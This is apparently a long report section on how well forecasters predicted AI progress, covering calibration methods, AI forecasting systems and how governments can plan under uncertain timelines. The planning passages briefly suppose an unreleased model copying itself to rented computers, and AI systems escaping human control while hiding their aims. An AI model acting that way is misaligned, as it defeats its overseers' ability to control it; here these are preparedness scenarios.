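Forecasters went wrong by assuming that the same tasks are hard for AI and for people. In her ten predictions for 2026, for example, which she reviewed in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party and a 20% chance of being able to write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, though it was unclear whether they could write up the results well enough to publish. Nobody had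 documented an AI organising a party from start to finish.

### Betting on no change

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitics, where the status quo usually holds until a question's deadline. A habit of predicting no change could explain why they gave AI's results such low probabilities in the 2022 tournament. In that tournament, they also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

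Their climate forecasts are hard to reconcile with that habit, since they expected far more carbon capture than took place. More recent AI forecasts also count against it. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did and nine years earlier than the public did. According to the institute's report on AI research and development, a quarter of the superforecasters had already expected AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030.

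The forecasters were partly different people, and by 2026 any forecaster could see several years of rapid progress. Superforecasters plausibly began with a sensible default for a subject they didn't know well, and dropped it as the evidence came in.

### Unreleased models

Cotra's forecasts for 2025 are an unusually clean test of how much it matters that forecasters don't know about models that labs have not yet announced. She registered them on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3, as she recounts on Planned Obsolescence. Her forecast was too low on FrontierMath, where o3 scored far higher than earlier models. Her forecasts for nearly all the other benchmarks were too high, although she knew just as little about o3 when she made them.

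Unreleased models can explain only small errors in timing. If the best one is three months ahead of the public models, an outsider's otherwise correct forecast will be about three months late. That delay is enough to make a forecast for the end of the year wrong, but it can't explain a forecast of 2054.

Access to unreleased models does not guarantee accurate forecasts. Amodei could see Anthropic's models before anyone outside the company, but the date he predicted for AI writing 90% of code was still too early. He lacked information about how other companies would work.

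### Errors in the other direction

Most forecasts that were too fast concerned what AI would do for someone, and three explanations come up repeatedly.

Some forecasters treated a test score as a measure of usefulness. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports this. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of well-defined problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. Revenue is the exception, because it grew faster than either group expected.

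Other forecasts ignored the time that organisations need to reorganise around AI. This explanation fits Musk's robotaxis and Klarna's customer service, but not METR's first trial, in which developers already had the tools and still took longer with them than without. It also doesn't fit Chegg, whose customers left without any organisation having to change first.

The third explanation is that people who sell AI benefit from promising a lot. The Economist, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that some of the grandest claims come "with at least one eye on marketing". A reader of Todd's March 2025 essay *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that these incentives make chief executives' statements weak evidence.

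Incentives cannot fully explain the errors. The economists and machine-learning experts who forecast METR's trial had nothing to sell and could earn money for accuracy, yet they also expected far too much of AI. Hassabis had as much reason to exaggerate as any other company leader, but his forecast for a Millennium problem was only a few months too early. It makes sense to discount company leaders' forecasts for salesmanship, but ignoring them altogether would have meant missing some of the best forecasts of AI in mathematics.

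In late 2025 Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted Amodei's and Musk's predictions with experts' expectations of slower progress. Musk's deadline passed without an AI smarter than any human. But the experts in LEAP greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath, so neither camp was right about everything.

### Which questions people ask and which misses they retell

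People usually choose forecasting questions because the answers are uncertain and easy to check, so the record of forecasts is not a random sample of possible events. For AI, they tend to choose new benchmarks with low scores, and few write questions about abilities that have barely changed in years. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a question about a new benchmark is often about a score that is about to rise sharply.

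Cotra noticed that she had chosen her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. By August AI was reaching them 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but because of how she had chosen them, she didn't think she should automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events. Epoch AI's measurements of acceleration have the same limitation, because they come mostly from programming and mathematics.

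A second filter operates after the results come in. Suppose a perfectly calibrated group makes a hundred independent forecasts. About ten outcomes will be above its 90th percentile and about ten below its 10th. An article about only the first ten would describe real misses but mislead readers about the group's calibration. AI Forecast Ledger filters in the opposite direction, because it collects what it calls "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be bold.

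Accurate forecasts get less attention than inaccurate ones. In 2023 Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 survey of AI researchers with what had happened since, and judged that overall the researchers had got the pace "just right". A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* suspected that the 2016 group had been lucky, because respondents to the 2022 survey had put several milestones about five years away that ChatGPT reached within months.

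Selection also affects the claim that AI can now forecast as well as people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably closed the gap on the institute's own benchmark. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objects that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term and rich in data, which favors AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer, but short-term questions do always resolve before long-term ones.

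Selection can't explain all of the forecasting errors. FrontierMath was an obvious benchmark to ask about, and forecasters knew it was new. They could have allowed for the usual rise in scores on new benchmarks, but mostly didn't allow enough. Because of selection, though, underestimates of progress on the famous benchmarks are weaker evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress in general.

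### When politics and economics matter more

People who forecast AI well have mostly done so by taking trend lines seriously. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that this advantage is shrinking because the course of AI now depends more on politics, the economy and culture. Trend lines don't show whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, or whether job losses will cause a populist backlash.

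Nardo's main evidence is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly described chatbots that reason in notes to themselves and then become agents. But it also predicted a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological zones, and neither happened as described. AI 2027 shows a similar pattern. It predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. It also gave the leading American company a lead of three to nine months, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo later put the actual lead at two months or less.

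Nardo adds that forecasts have become vaguer. The 2021 essay, which Kokotajlo wrote alone and quickly, described one specific future five years ahead. A team spent months on AI 2027, which covered a shorter period yet came with wide ranges of dates. This part of the argument is weaker because wider ranges may only mean that the forecasters have become more honest about what they don't know. Both examples also come from one forecaster, who is well known largely because the technical half of his 2021 essay proved so accurate.

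The failed political predictions were also all predictions of change. Forecasters expected changes in propaganda, public concern and Chinese consolidation that did not arrive on time. On these questions, the superforecasters' supposed habit of betting on no change would have worked better than the technical forecasters' habit of expecting growth. Betting on no change may not keep working, because by Nardo's account AI politics was dormant only until mid-2026, when Mythos Preview revived it.

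## Methods for better calibrated forecasts

A forecaster's judgement is worth having only if it is more accurate than extending a trend line, which anyone can do. In the 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters, individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple trend extrapolation.

### Trend lines as a baseline

A forecaster can make a baseline forecast for a benchmark by listing the best score at each date, converting the scores to log-odds, fitting a straight line and extending it. Working in log-odds keeps the forecast below 100%. To see how far to trust the line, the forecaster can backtest it by hiding the most recent scores, predicting them from the older ones and measuring the error.

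Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six such methods on 38 language models. They sorted the models into four groups by release date and predicted each group after the first from all the earlier ones. Predicting the best models' scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Predicting a model's general ability from its release date, and then its score from that ability, reduced the error to 8.2 points. They measured general ability by the main factor behind scores on several benchmarks. When they instead used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' answers, the error was 9.5 points.

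Pimpale and colleagues then used the Chatbot Arena ratings to forecast three benchmarks for January 2026. AI Digest's respondents had forecast the same benchmarks for almost the same date, so the two sets of forecasts can be compared directly.

| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Median respondent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

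The trend was slightly closer on two benchmarks and much further off on the third. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues had no public scores from agents with carefully tuned tools and prompts, so they extrapolated from weaker agents than the ones that set the record. Even a mechanical trend depends on which data someone chooses to extend. When they used only their own simple agent on SWE-bench Verified, their forecast was 54% instead of 87%.

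The forecaster must also choose the maximum possible score. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 50% to 70% in a year. If the maximum is 100%, steady progress in log-odds takes it to 93% two years later. If faulty questions limit scores to 90%, the same method gives 87%. OpenAI later found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, so a maximum below 100% may be one reason both forecasts for it were too high.

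Forecasts that extend a trend line go wrong when the trend changes. Sarma and colleagues also warn of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. If developers train models to do well on a particular benchmark, a trend line may predict the scores correctly while the scores overstate the ability the benchmark was meant to measure.

### Predicting performance from computation

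A company planning an expensive model can first train cheaper ones and measure how their scores rise with computation. According to *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), backtests on one benchmark gave useful forecasts when the cheaper models had used at least about a hundredth of the target model's computation. When all of them had used less, the errors grew and the fitted curve became unreliable. If training computation grows fourfold a year, it takes a little over three years to grow by a factor of 100, though developers will also have changed their methods by then.

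Small models often score zero on hard benchmarks, which leaves nothing to extrapolate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by giving models hints of varying strength on the benchmark's questions, fitting one curve that relates scores to both computation and hint strength, and using it to predict how larger models will score without hints.

Outsiders, who can't run such experiments on a company's unreleased models, can study what other developers have achieved with a given amount of computation. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of training computation. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models above the boundary was within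 two percentage points of the intended 2%. On difficult mathematics problems, the boundary kept rising.

This is limited evidence for forecasting, because Zhang and colleagues tested the boundary only at levels of computation that the earlier models had already covered, and not on larger models. The three-month period was also short. The boundary moved most clearly in mathematics, where forecasters have made some of their worst underestimates.

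Forecasters can also combine many benchmarks into one scale, so that the trend can continue after any single benchmark becomes too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, the best models' ability rose roughly in a straight line, by about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 each year. Extending the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Ho and colleagues chose that date as a hard test because reasoning models appeared just afterwards.

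Ho and colleagues also tested whether the index could reveal a change of pace. In simulations where progress suddenly doubled in speed, their method usually detected the change within two to three months. But it also gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations without an acceleration. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has just sped up, an alarm should raise that probability only to about 40%, even if the method never misses a real acceleration. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

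### Taking the median

Combining several people's forecasts removes some of their individual mistakes. The median is a good choice for dates because one extreme answer hardly affects it. If five people expect a milestone in 2028, 2030, 2031, 2040 and 2100, the median is 2031, while the mean is almost 2046.

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, surveys experts about threats to American democracy. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little scored the experts' forecasts for 69 events, with an average of 254 forecasts per event. Individual forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.17 for the median forecasts.

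The improvement was modest because the experts shared a bias. On average they gave these events a 45% chance, but only 22% happened. A median can't correct an error that most of the group makes, so the forecast from LEAP's panel of 339 experts could still be far too low on FrontierMath. A single median is also uninformative when people split into two camps, as AI researchers did over the automation of all occupations.

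Adding more forecasters can make a combined forecast less accurate. In early 2026 Metaculus compared teams of AI forecasting bots with a team of professional human forecasters. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the best bot alone scored −4.5, and teams of the best two to ten bots scored around −2. Accuracy then fell as teams grew, up to about 50 bots, because the added bots were less skilled.

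An unweighted median of forecasts from reasonably skilled people is a sensible default. Earlier research supported giving better forecasters more weight, but a preregistered study dated May 2026, listed in RePEc's *nep-for New Economics Papers* (2026), tested weighting schemes from many researchers and did not confirm the benefit.

### Recalibration

A shared bias can be removed afterwards if the group has a record. Recalibration means adjusting new forecasts by the errors in old ones. For a probability or a bounded score, a simple version is:

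log-odds of corrected forecast = a + b × log-odds of original forecast

The number a moves every forecast up or down. For probabilities, a value of b below 1 pulls overconfident forecasts towards 50%, and a value above 1 pushes underconfident ones away from it. Forecasters call this Platt scaling. For a range, they can also multiply the width by the factor that would have made past ranges contain the intended share of outcomes.

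The ten benchmark forecasts by Ruth, the imaginary forecaster, were all too low, by 13 percentage points on average. Adding 13 points to every new forecast would turn a forecast of 90% into 103%, which is impossible. In log-odds, her forecasts were too low by 0.57 on average. Adding 0.57 to the log-odds of each new forecast keeps it below 100%, turning 50% into 64% and 90% into 94%.

This works if Ruth keeps making the same mistake. But she has seen her results too, and may have already raised her forecasts. Suppose that next year she forecasts a benchmark result that she would once have put at 50%, and the true result is 64%.

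| What Ruth has done | Her forecast | After correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed nothing | 50% | 64% | 64% |
| Removed half her bias | 57% | 70% | 64% |
| Removed all her bias | 64% | 76% | 64% |

If a forecaster has already removed all her bias, the correction turns a perfect forecast into one that is 12 points too high. If she has removed half, it turns a forecast that is 7 points too low into one that is 6 points too high. Correction helps only when forecasters have removed less than about half the bias themselves.

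After seeing the surprising MATH result of 2022, Steinhardt made a forecast for 2023 that was slightly too high. Adding the crowd's error from the year before would have made his forecast much worse.

A single year of real forecasts may not justify any correction. In log-odds, the median AI Digest forecasts for 2025 were too high by 0.55 on SWE-bench Verified and too low by 0.03 on FrontierMath, 0.57 on OSWorld and 1.03 on Cybench. On average, they were too low by 0.27, with a standard error of 0.34, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Respondents' 80% intervals also contained about 80% of the results, so there was no reason to widen them.

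Revenue is a better candidate, but the size of the correction depends on why the forecast was wrong. The 2025 result was 1.9 times the median forecast. Applying that factor to the superforecasters' $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 gives $171 billion. But part of the 2025 error came from an outdated starting figure, which need not recur. Without that part, the factor is about 1.4 and the corrected forecast is $125 billion. (The two forecasts came from different groups and covered slightly different companies, so neither number deserves much confidence.)

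Bright Line Watch recalibrates expert forecasts in its published work. Little fitted a flexible curve relating the experts' median probabilities to what happened. Adjusting the medians with this curve improved their Brier score from 0.17 to 0.10. For example, the adjustment lowered the median from 50% to 14% for the removal of the Senate parliamentarian.

The improvement on new questions will probably be smaller, because Little seems to have scored the curve on the same 69 events used to fit it. The experts' bias also varied between surveys, so no fixed adjustment would have been right for all of them. In October 2024, they gave negative events a 44% chance on average, and 11% of them occurred, a much larger gap than in the full record.

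In Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), experts gave a 14% chance, after adjustment, that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede after the 2026 elections. Metaculus forecasters gave 17%. The experts also answered a new type of question, about what would follow if such an event occurred. Bright Line Watch could not adjust these answers because it had no earlier answers of that type to compare with results. AI forecasters often have the same problem, since each new benchmark or milestone differs from the last.

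Recalibration has also helped bots slightly. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's experiments, reports that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens first. The answers can show which evidence would change people's minds, and so which tests are worth running.

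In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The main question was whether AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Participants then answered again, assuming that AI had achieved certain results.

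| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

Most of the gap between the groups disappeared when they assumed that AI could complete month-long projects. Testing AI on such projects would therefore be valuable, at least for persuading superforecasters. Assuming that AI would score above human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, made little difference to either group, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027.

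Simple arithmetic explains why an expected result can't change much. If A is the acceleration and B is the test result, then:

P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × (1 − P(B))

A test is informative only if its result is in doubt. Suppose a forecaster gives the acceleration an 8% chance and the test result a 90% chance. Even if she thinks acceleration is impossible without that result, seeing it raises her forecast only to about 9% (8%/0.9).

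The study also found that experts and superforecasters disagreed about what fast AI progress would do to the world, as well as whether it would happen. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration in AI progress, but a gap remained.

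These medians come from 18 participants and could change a good deal in a larger study. METR also found signs that some participants had understood the questions differently. Conditional forecasts are hard to score because many of the conditions never occur. Forecasters also sometimes ignore the condition, as Bright Line Watch found in one of the written explanations from FutureSearch, an AI forecasting system.

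When the condition occurs, forecasters may update less than they said they would. The epidemic forecasts made before and after AI matched top virologists weakly suggest this, but they came from different groups. Asking the same people again after a result would show whether their conditional forecasts predict how they update.

### Short-term questions and data on real use

Questions that resolve within weeks or months, rather than ten years, let forecasters learn from their mistakes quickly, provided someone publishes their scores. In a Metaculus survey reported in *AI forecasting in 2026*, 54% of participants said MiniBench, a series of quick automated questions, was useful for improving their bots.

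Detecting poor calibration takes many questions. If a forecaster's 80% intervals contain only 65% of outcomes, about 60 independent questions are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the problem at the usual 5% significance level. Sixty benchmark scores from the same quarter would not be enough, because they are not independent. A useful series would spread its questions over time and cover quantities such as prices, revenue and hours of use as well as benchmark scores.

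Questions that resolve soon favour some forecasting methods over others. A forecaster who assumes no change may do well over six weeks and badly over three years. A good short-term record is therefore a reason to trust someone's next short-term forecast, but only modest evidence that their forecast for 2035 will be accurate.

Better measurements of what AI is already doing would improve long forecasts more directly. If the extra speed that AI gives programmers doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumed, the date of an automated coder depends heavily on today's uplift:

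| Current uplift | Time until 20-fold uplift |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 33 months |
| 2 times as fast | 21 months |
| 4 times as fast | 13 months |

All three starting values were plausible on the evidence available in 2026, so uncertainty about the present is enough to move the forecast by 20 months. More experiments like METR's fixed research task, with a group that works without AI, could narrow that uncertainty. Company records of which tasks people give to AI and how much of the result they keep could also help, and would show the direction of change even if no one could run a proper trial.

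### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can answer far more questions than human experts. Alexander paid $8 for a FutureSearch forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. If these systems were as accurate as the best human forecasters, anyone planning around AI could update hundreds of forecasts every week.

The Forecasting Research Institute tests large language models on ForecastBench, which poses 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, published by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in October 2025, reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, after adjusting for question difficulty. Extending the trend, they expected AI to match superforecasters in November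 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters, four months before that central date and well inside the interval. By then, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. They may still differ in skill, because a test can miss a real difference when the scores are uncertain.

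The main dispute is over the human baseline. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in July 2024, and newer models have answered different questions, so it compares the two through other models whose questions overlap. It acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 mostly worked alone and rarely updated, while they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. This is a strong objection to any claim that AI now matches the best human forecasting, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that AI matches the median of superforecasters working separately. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

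A further problem is that systems can score well by copying accurate prediction market prices, which doesn't help with questions that have no market. ForecastBench allows systems to see a question's current market price, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including Cassi's system and the superforecaster median, had demonstrably beaten those prices.

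Some claims that AI systems match superforecasters rely on questions that had already resolved. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose results on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, that comparison was retrospective, and 1.65% of the system's searches returned information from after the forecast date. Even a few leaked answers can matter when the difference in Brier score is only 0.003.

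Metaculus avoids both problems by having people and bots answer the same new questions at the same time, with the professionals' forecasts hidden from the bots. In the spring 2026 tournament, the bot team scored −1.25 against a team of ten professionals on 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, the score had been −20. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's earlier results as evidence that professionals were still far ahead, and the new result weakens that argument. Individually, however, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot.

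AI systems seem especially good at checking details. Bright Line Watch found that two of them had correctly identified that a former admiral's candidacy for Congress already satisfied one of its questions, while Metaculus forecasters still gave the event a 7% chance. But one of the same systems gave a 98% chance to the repeal of a state law protecting free speech, based on evidence that Bright Line Watch judged insufficient. A person should check any near-certain AI forecast against the exact wording of the question.

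None of these comparisons shows how well AI systems forecast AI progress. ForecastBench publishes its results by question source. AI was one of 17 subject categories in Metaculus's spring tournament, but Metaculus reported no separate score for it. If the 99 shared questions were spread evenly across categories, only about six would concern AI. Some of those would be about business events, such as whether OpenAI would file to sell shares, which have little to do with what the next model can do.

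AI systems may forecast less accurately on this subject than their average scores suggest. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the benchmark favours short-term questions, and Alexander doubts that the systems' skill extends to long-term or very unusual events. He asked two of them for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centres, and got 1% and 2.2%. He wasn't persuaded, partly because AI specialists have beaten superforecasters on AI before, but he admitted that he might simply dislike the answer.

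LEAP's organisers could easily run a direct test by having AI systems answer its questions at the same time as the panel, without seeing the panel's forecasts. They could then score both against a trend line fixed on the day they answered.

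## Planning when forecasts may be wrong

A government or company that plans to be ready by the median forecast date will be late half the time, even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated. That makes sense only if being late is no worse than being early, so planners need to compare the harms of each before choosing a date.

### The best date to be ready

Suppose an organisation is preparing for a new AI ability. Each month it is ready early costs one unit, for staff and upkeep, and each month it is late costs k units. Let F(T) be the probability that the ability arrives by date T.

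Now suppose the organisation considers being ready a month after T instead of at T. With probability 1 − F(T), the ability hasn't arrived, and the delay saves one unit. With probability F(T), it has arrived, and the delay costs k units. Waiting pays as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected cost, so the best date is the one at which they are equal:

1 − F(T) = k × F(T), which gives F(T) = 1/(1 + k)

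If being a month late is as bad as being a month early, k is 1 and the best date is the median. If being late is four times as bad, the best date is the one by which the ability has a 20% chance of arriving. If it is nine times as bad, the best date is the one by which that chance is 10%.

A shop can use the same mathematics to decide how much stock to order when running out and over-ordering have different costs, as *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (2024) explains. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) traces the general result to 1978.

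### A planning date for general AI

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists whether more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as commercially available AI that outperforms a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplied by 80%, these give overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%.

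| Year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance | k for which this is the best date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 4 |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 0.67 |

With k = 4, the planning date is 2039. With k = 1, it falls between 2050 and 2065, later than the panel's median of 2050, because that median leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't come this century. Multiplying medians gives only an approximate result, since the expert who gives the median answer to one question may not give it to the other.

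Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated the pace of AI progress over the previous 18 months. If the panel's dates are five years too late, the k = 4 date moves from 2039 to 2034. An organisation that kept to 2039 would then have about a 29% chance of being late instead of 20%, assuming that the probability rises steadily between the panel's dates. On average, the mistake would do as much harm as being ready 14 months too early. The correction is more urgent for an organisation that needs five years to prepare, because it would have to start in 2029 instead of 2034.

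The choice of forecaster matters about as much as the choice of k. RAND and Centre for Future Generations (2025) consider AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, twelve years before the panel's 20% date, though the two milestones differ. The panel answered six months before METR reported how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

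The panel's question is a poor guide to when safeguards against misuse must be ready, because a model could be dangerous long before it meets this definition of AGI.

Some harms also come all at once, rather than growing with each month of delay. Suppose being late causes a loss equal to L months of upkeep, however short the delay. Waiting another month saves one month of upkeep but risks that loss, so the organisation should be ready once the monthly chance of arrival reaches 1/L. The panel's figures imply an average chance of about 1 in 700 a month until 2039, so the organisation should be ready now if L is more than 700. L could easily exceed 700 for a cheap safeguard against an epidemic.

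### Triggers and reviews

A trigger ties an action to a measurement instead of a date, as the capability thresholds in company policies do. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that such commitments work without a prediction of when a model will reach the threshold.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments planning for slow progress would need to revise their plans if AI could complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it automated more than half of AI research. The first trigger may be only months away. METR's latest tests suggest the best models can complete tasks that take people about a working week. If that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach two weeks by about March 2027, though real projects are messier than METR's tasks. The second trigger needs a clearer definition, because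 automating half of the coding in AI research is much easier than automating half of the work of developing ideas.

Triggers, like the buffers in company policies, must leave enough time to act, so they still depend on a forecast of how fast AI will advance. But that forecast covers months rather than decades, and recent data can inform it.

Sarma and colleagues want triggers to prompt a reassessment rather than an automatic response. They point out that AI has already passed professional exams and saturated tests that were meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People dispute what a threshold means when a model reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Mengesha and colleagues also see disputes over thresholds as a problem, but they want governments to be able to verify and enforce companies' commitments, because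 companies under commercial pressure tend to abandon voluntary restraint. Triggers that only prompt a reassessment are easier to agree on than automatic ones, but they are also easier to ignore.

A standing review takes place on a schedule, so it can catch changes that nobody wrote a trigger for. Reviews also need some protection against shifts in prevailing opinion. According to FutureSearch (2026), most of the forecasters it follows moved their AGI dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, and many then moved them later during 2025. Everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. An organisation that rewrote its plans each time would have reversed direction twice. In a useful review, people check whether new evidence changes a decision, which it often won't.

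### Scenarios as stress tests

Scenarios can show what a government lacks even if no one agrees on how likely they are. Britain shows the danger of preparing for only the most likely one. Mengesha and colleagues recount that pandemic influenza topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations didn't allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, so a government that needs three years to prepare for one would start a year late.

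Mengesha and colleagues chose varied scenarios in biology, hacking, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power, and asked what a government would have to be able to do in each. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers today, for example, someone would have to notice, and an agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to get the computers shut down.

In a pilot, a research team rated 13 of the 65 government abilities on its list. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities had no substitute, so a single gap could ruin the response. The ranking is only illustrative because the ratings came from the team itself, with at most two per ability. If a larger study confirmed the ranking, governments could start on the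 top abilities without first settling their disagreements about AI timelines.

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) present four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They consider all four plausible and call planning across several scenarios essential. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) likewise argues that public bodies need arrangements that work whether progress slows, continues or accelerates.

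Scenarios can go out of date too. In the OECD's stalled scenario, AI in 2030 can do tasks that take people hours. METR was already measuring week-long software tasks in November 2026, so the lowest scenario should now be one in which progress stops at today's level.

### Which policies depend on timing

In a report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much each depends on when advanced AI arrives. GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus drafted most of the text, and RAND researchers directed, checked and revised it. The report's advice is judgement rather than findings, so readers can assess the reasoning.

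| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a model shows a dangerous ability, before its release | The danger doesn't depend on wide use |
| Research, talent and computing infrastructure | Continuously | These take years to build, and stopping and starting is costly |
| Help for workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change | Governments can measure these effects |

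Some investments are useful however fast AI advances, such as technical experts in government, the ability to test models, and forums where countries can coordinate. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AI advances quickly, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it advances slowly. Sarma and colleagues ask governments to state openly how fast they assume AI will advance.

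For security and safety, they recommend planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared does much more harm than building a testing programme too early. This applies the planning-date rule with a high k.

Their advice on workers distinguishes building a safeguard from activating it. A government can wait for job losses before it pays out extra unemployment benefit, but it needs years to pass the laws and set up the retraining programmes. If it does this work in advance, it later needs only enough time to activate the safeguards, so it can wait for much better evidence before doing so. Anthropic gained the same advantage by preparing its stronger safeguards against biological risks long before it needed them.

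The advice on research depends on timing more than the table suggests. A ten-year research programme does little to reduce a danger that arrives in two years. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they describe would not be ready in time if the shortest credible timelines are right.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that AI's abilities change quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts on thin evidence may entrench an ineffective or even harmful measure. If it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave people exposed to serious harm.

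Waiting is hardest to justify when preparation takes a long time. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of AI systems escaping human control. If that risk is substantial, reducing it will take extensive technical work and new institutions. If AI also advances extremely fast and models often hide their aims, waiting until the danger is clear might not leave enough time.

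Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues against waiting for conclusive evidence before addressing severe harms, but it defers some risks until more is known about the abilities behind them. Google DeepMind expects to foresee the deferred risks in time if safety research speeds up alongside AI. That is also a forecast, and Anthropic's experience with biology is a reason to doubt it, since more powerful models arrived before laboratory studies of the earlier ones had finished.

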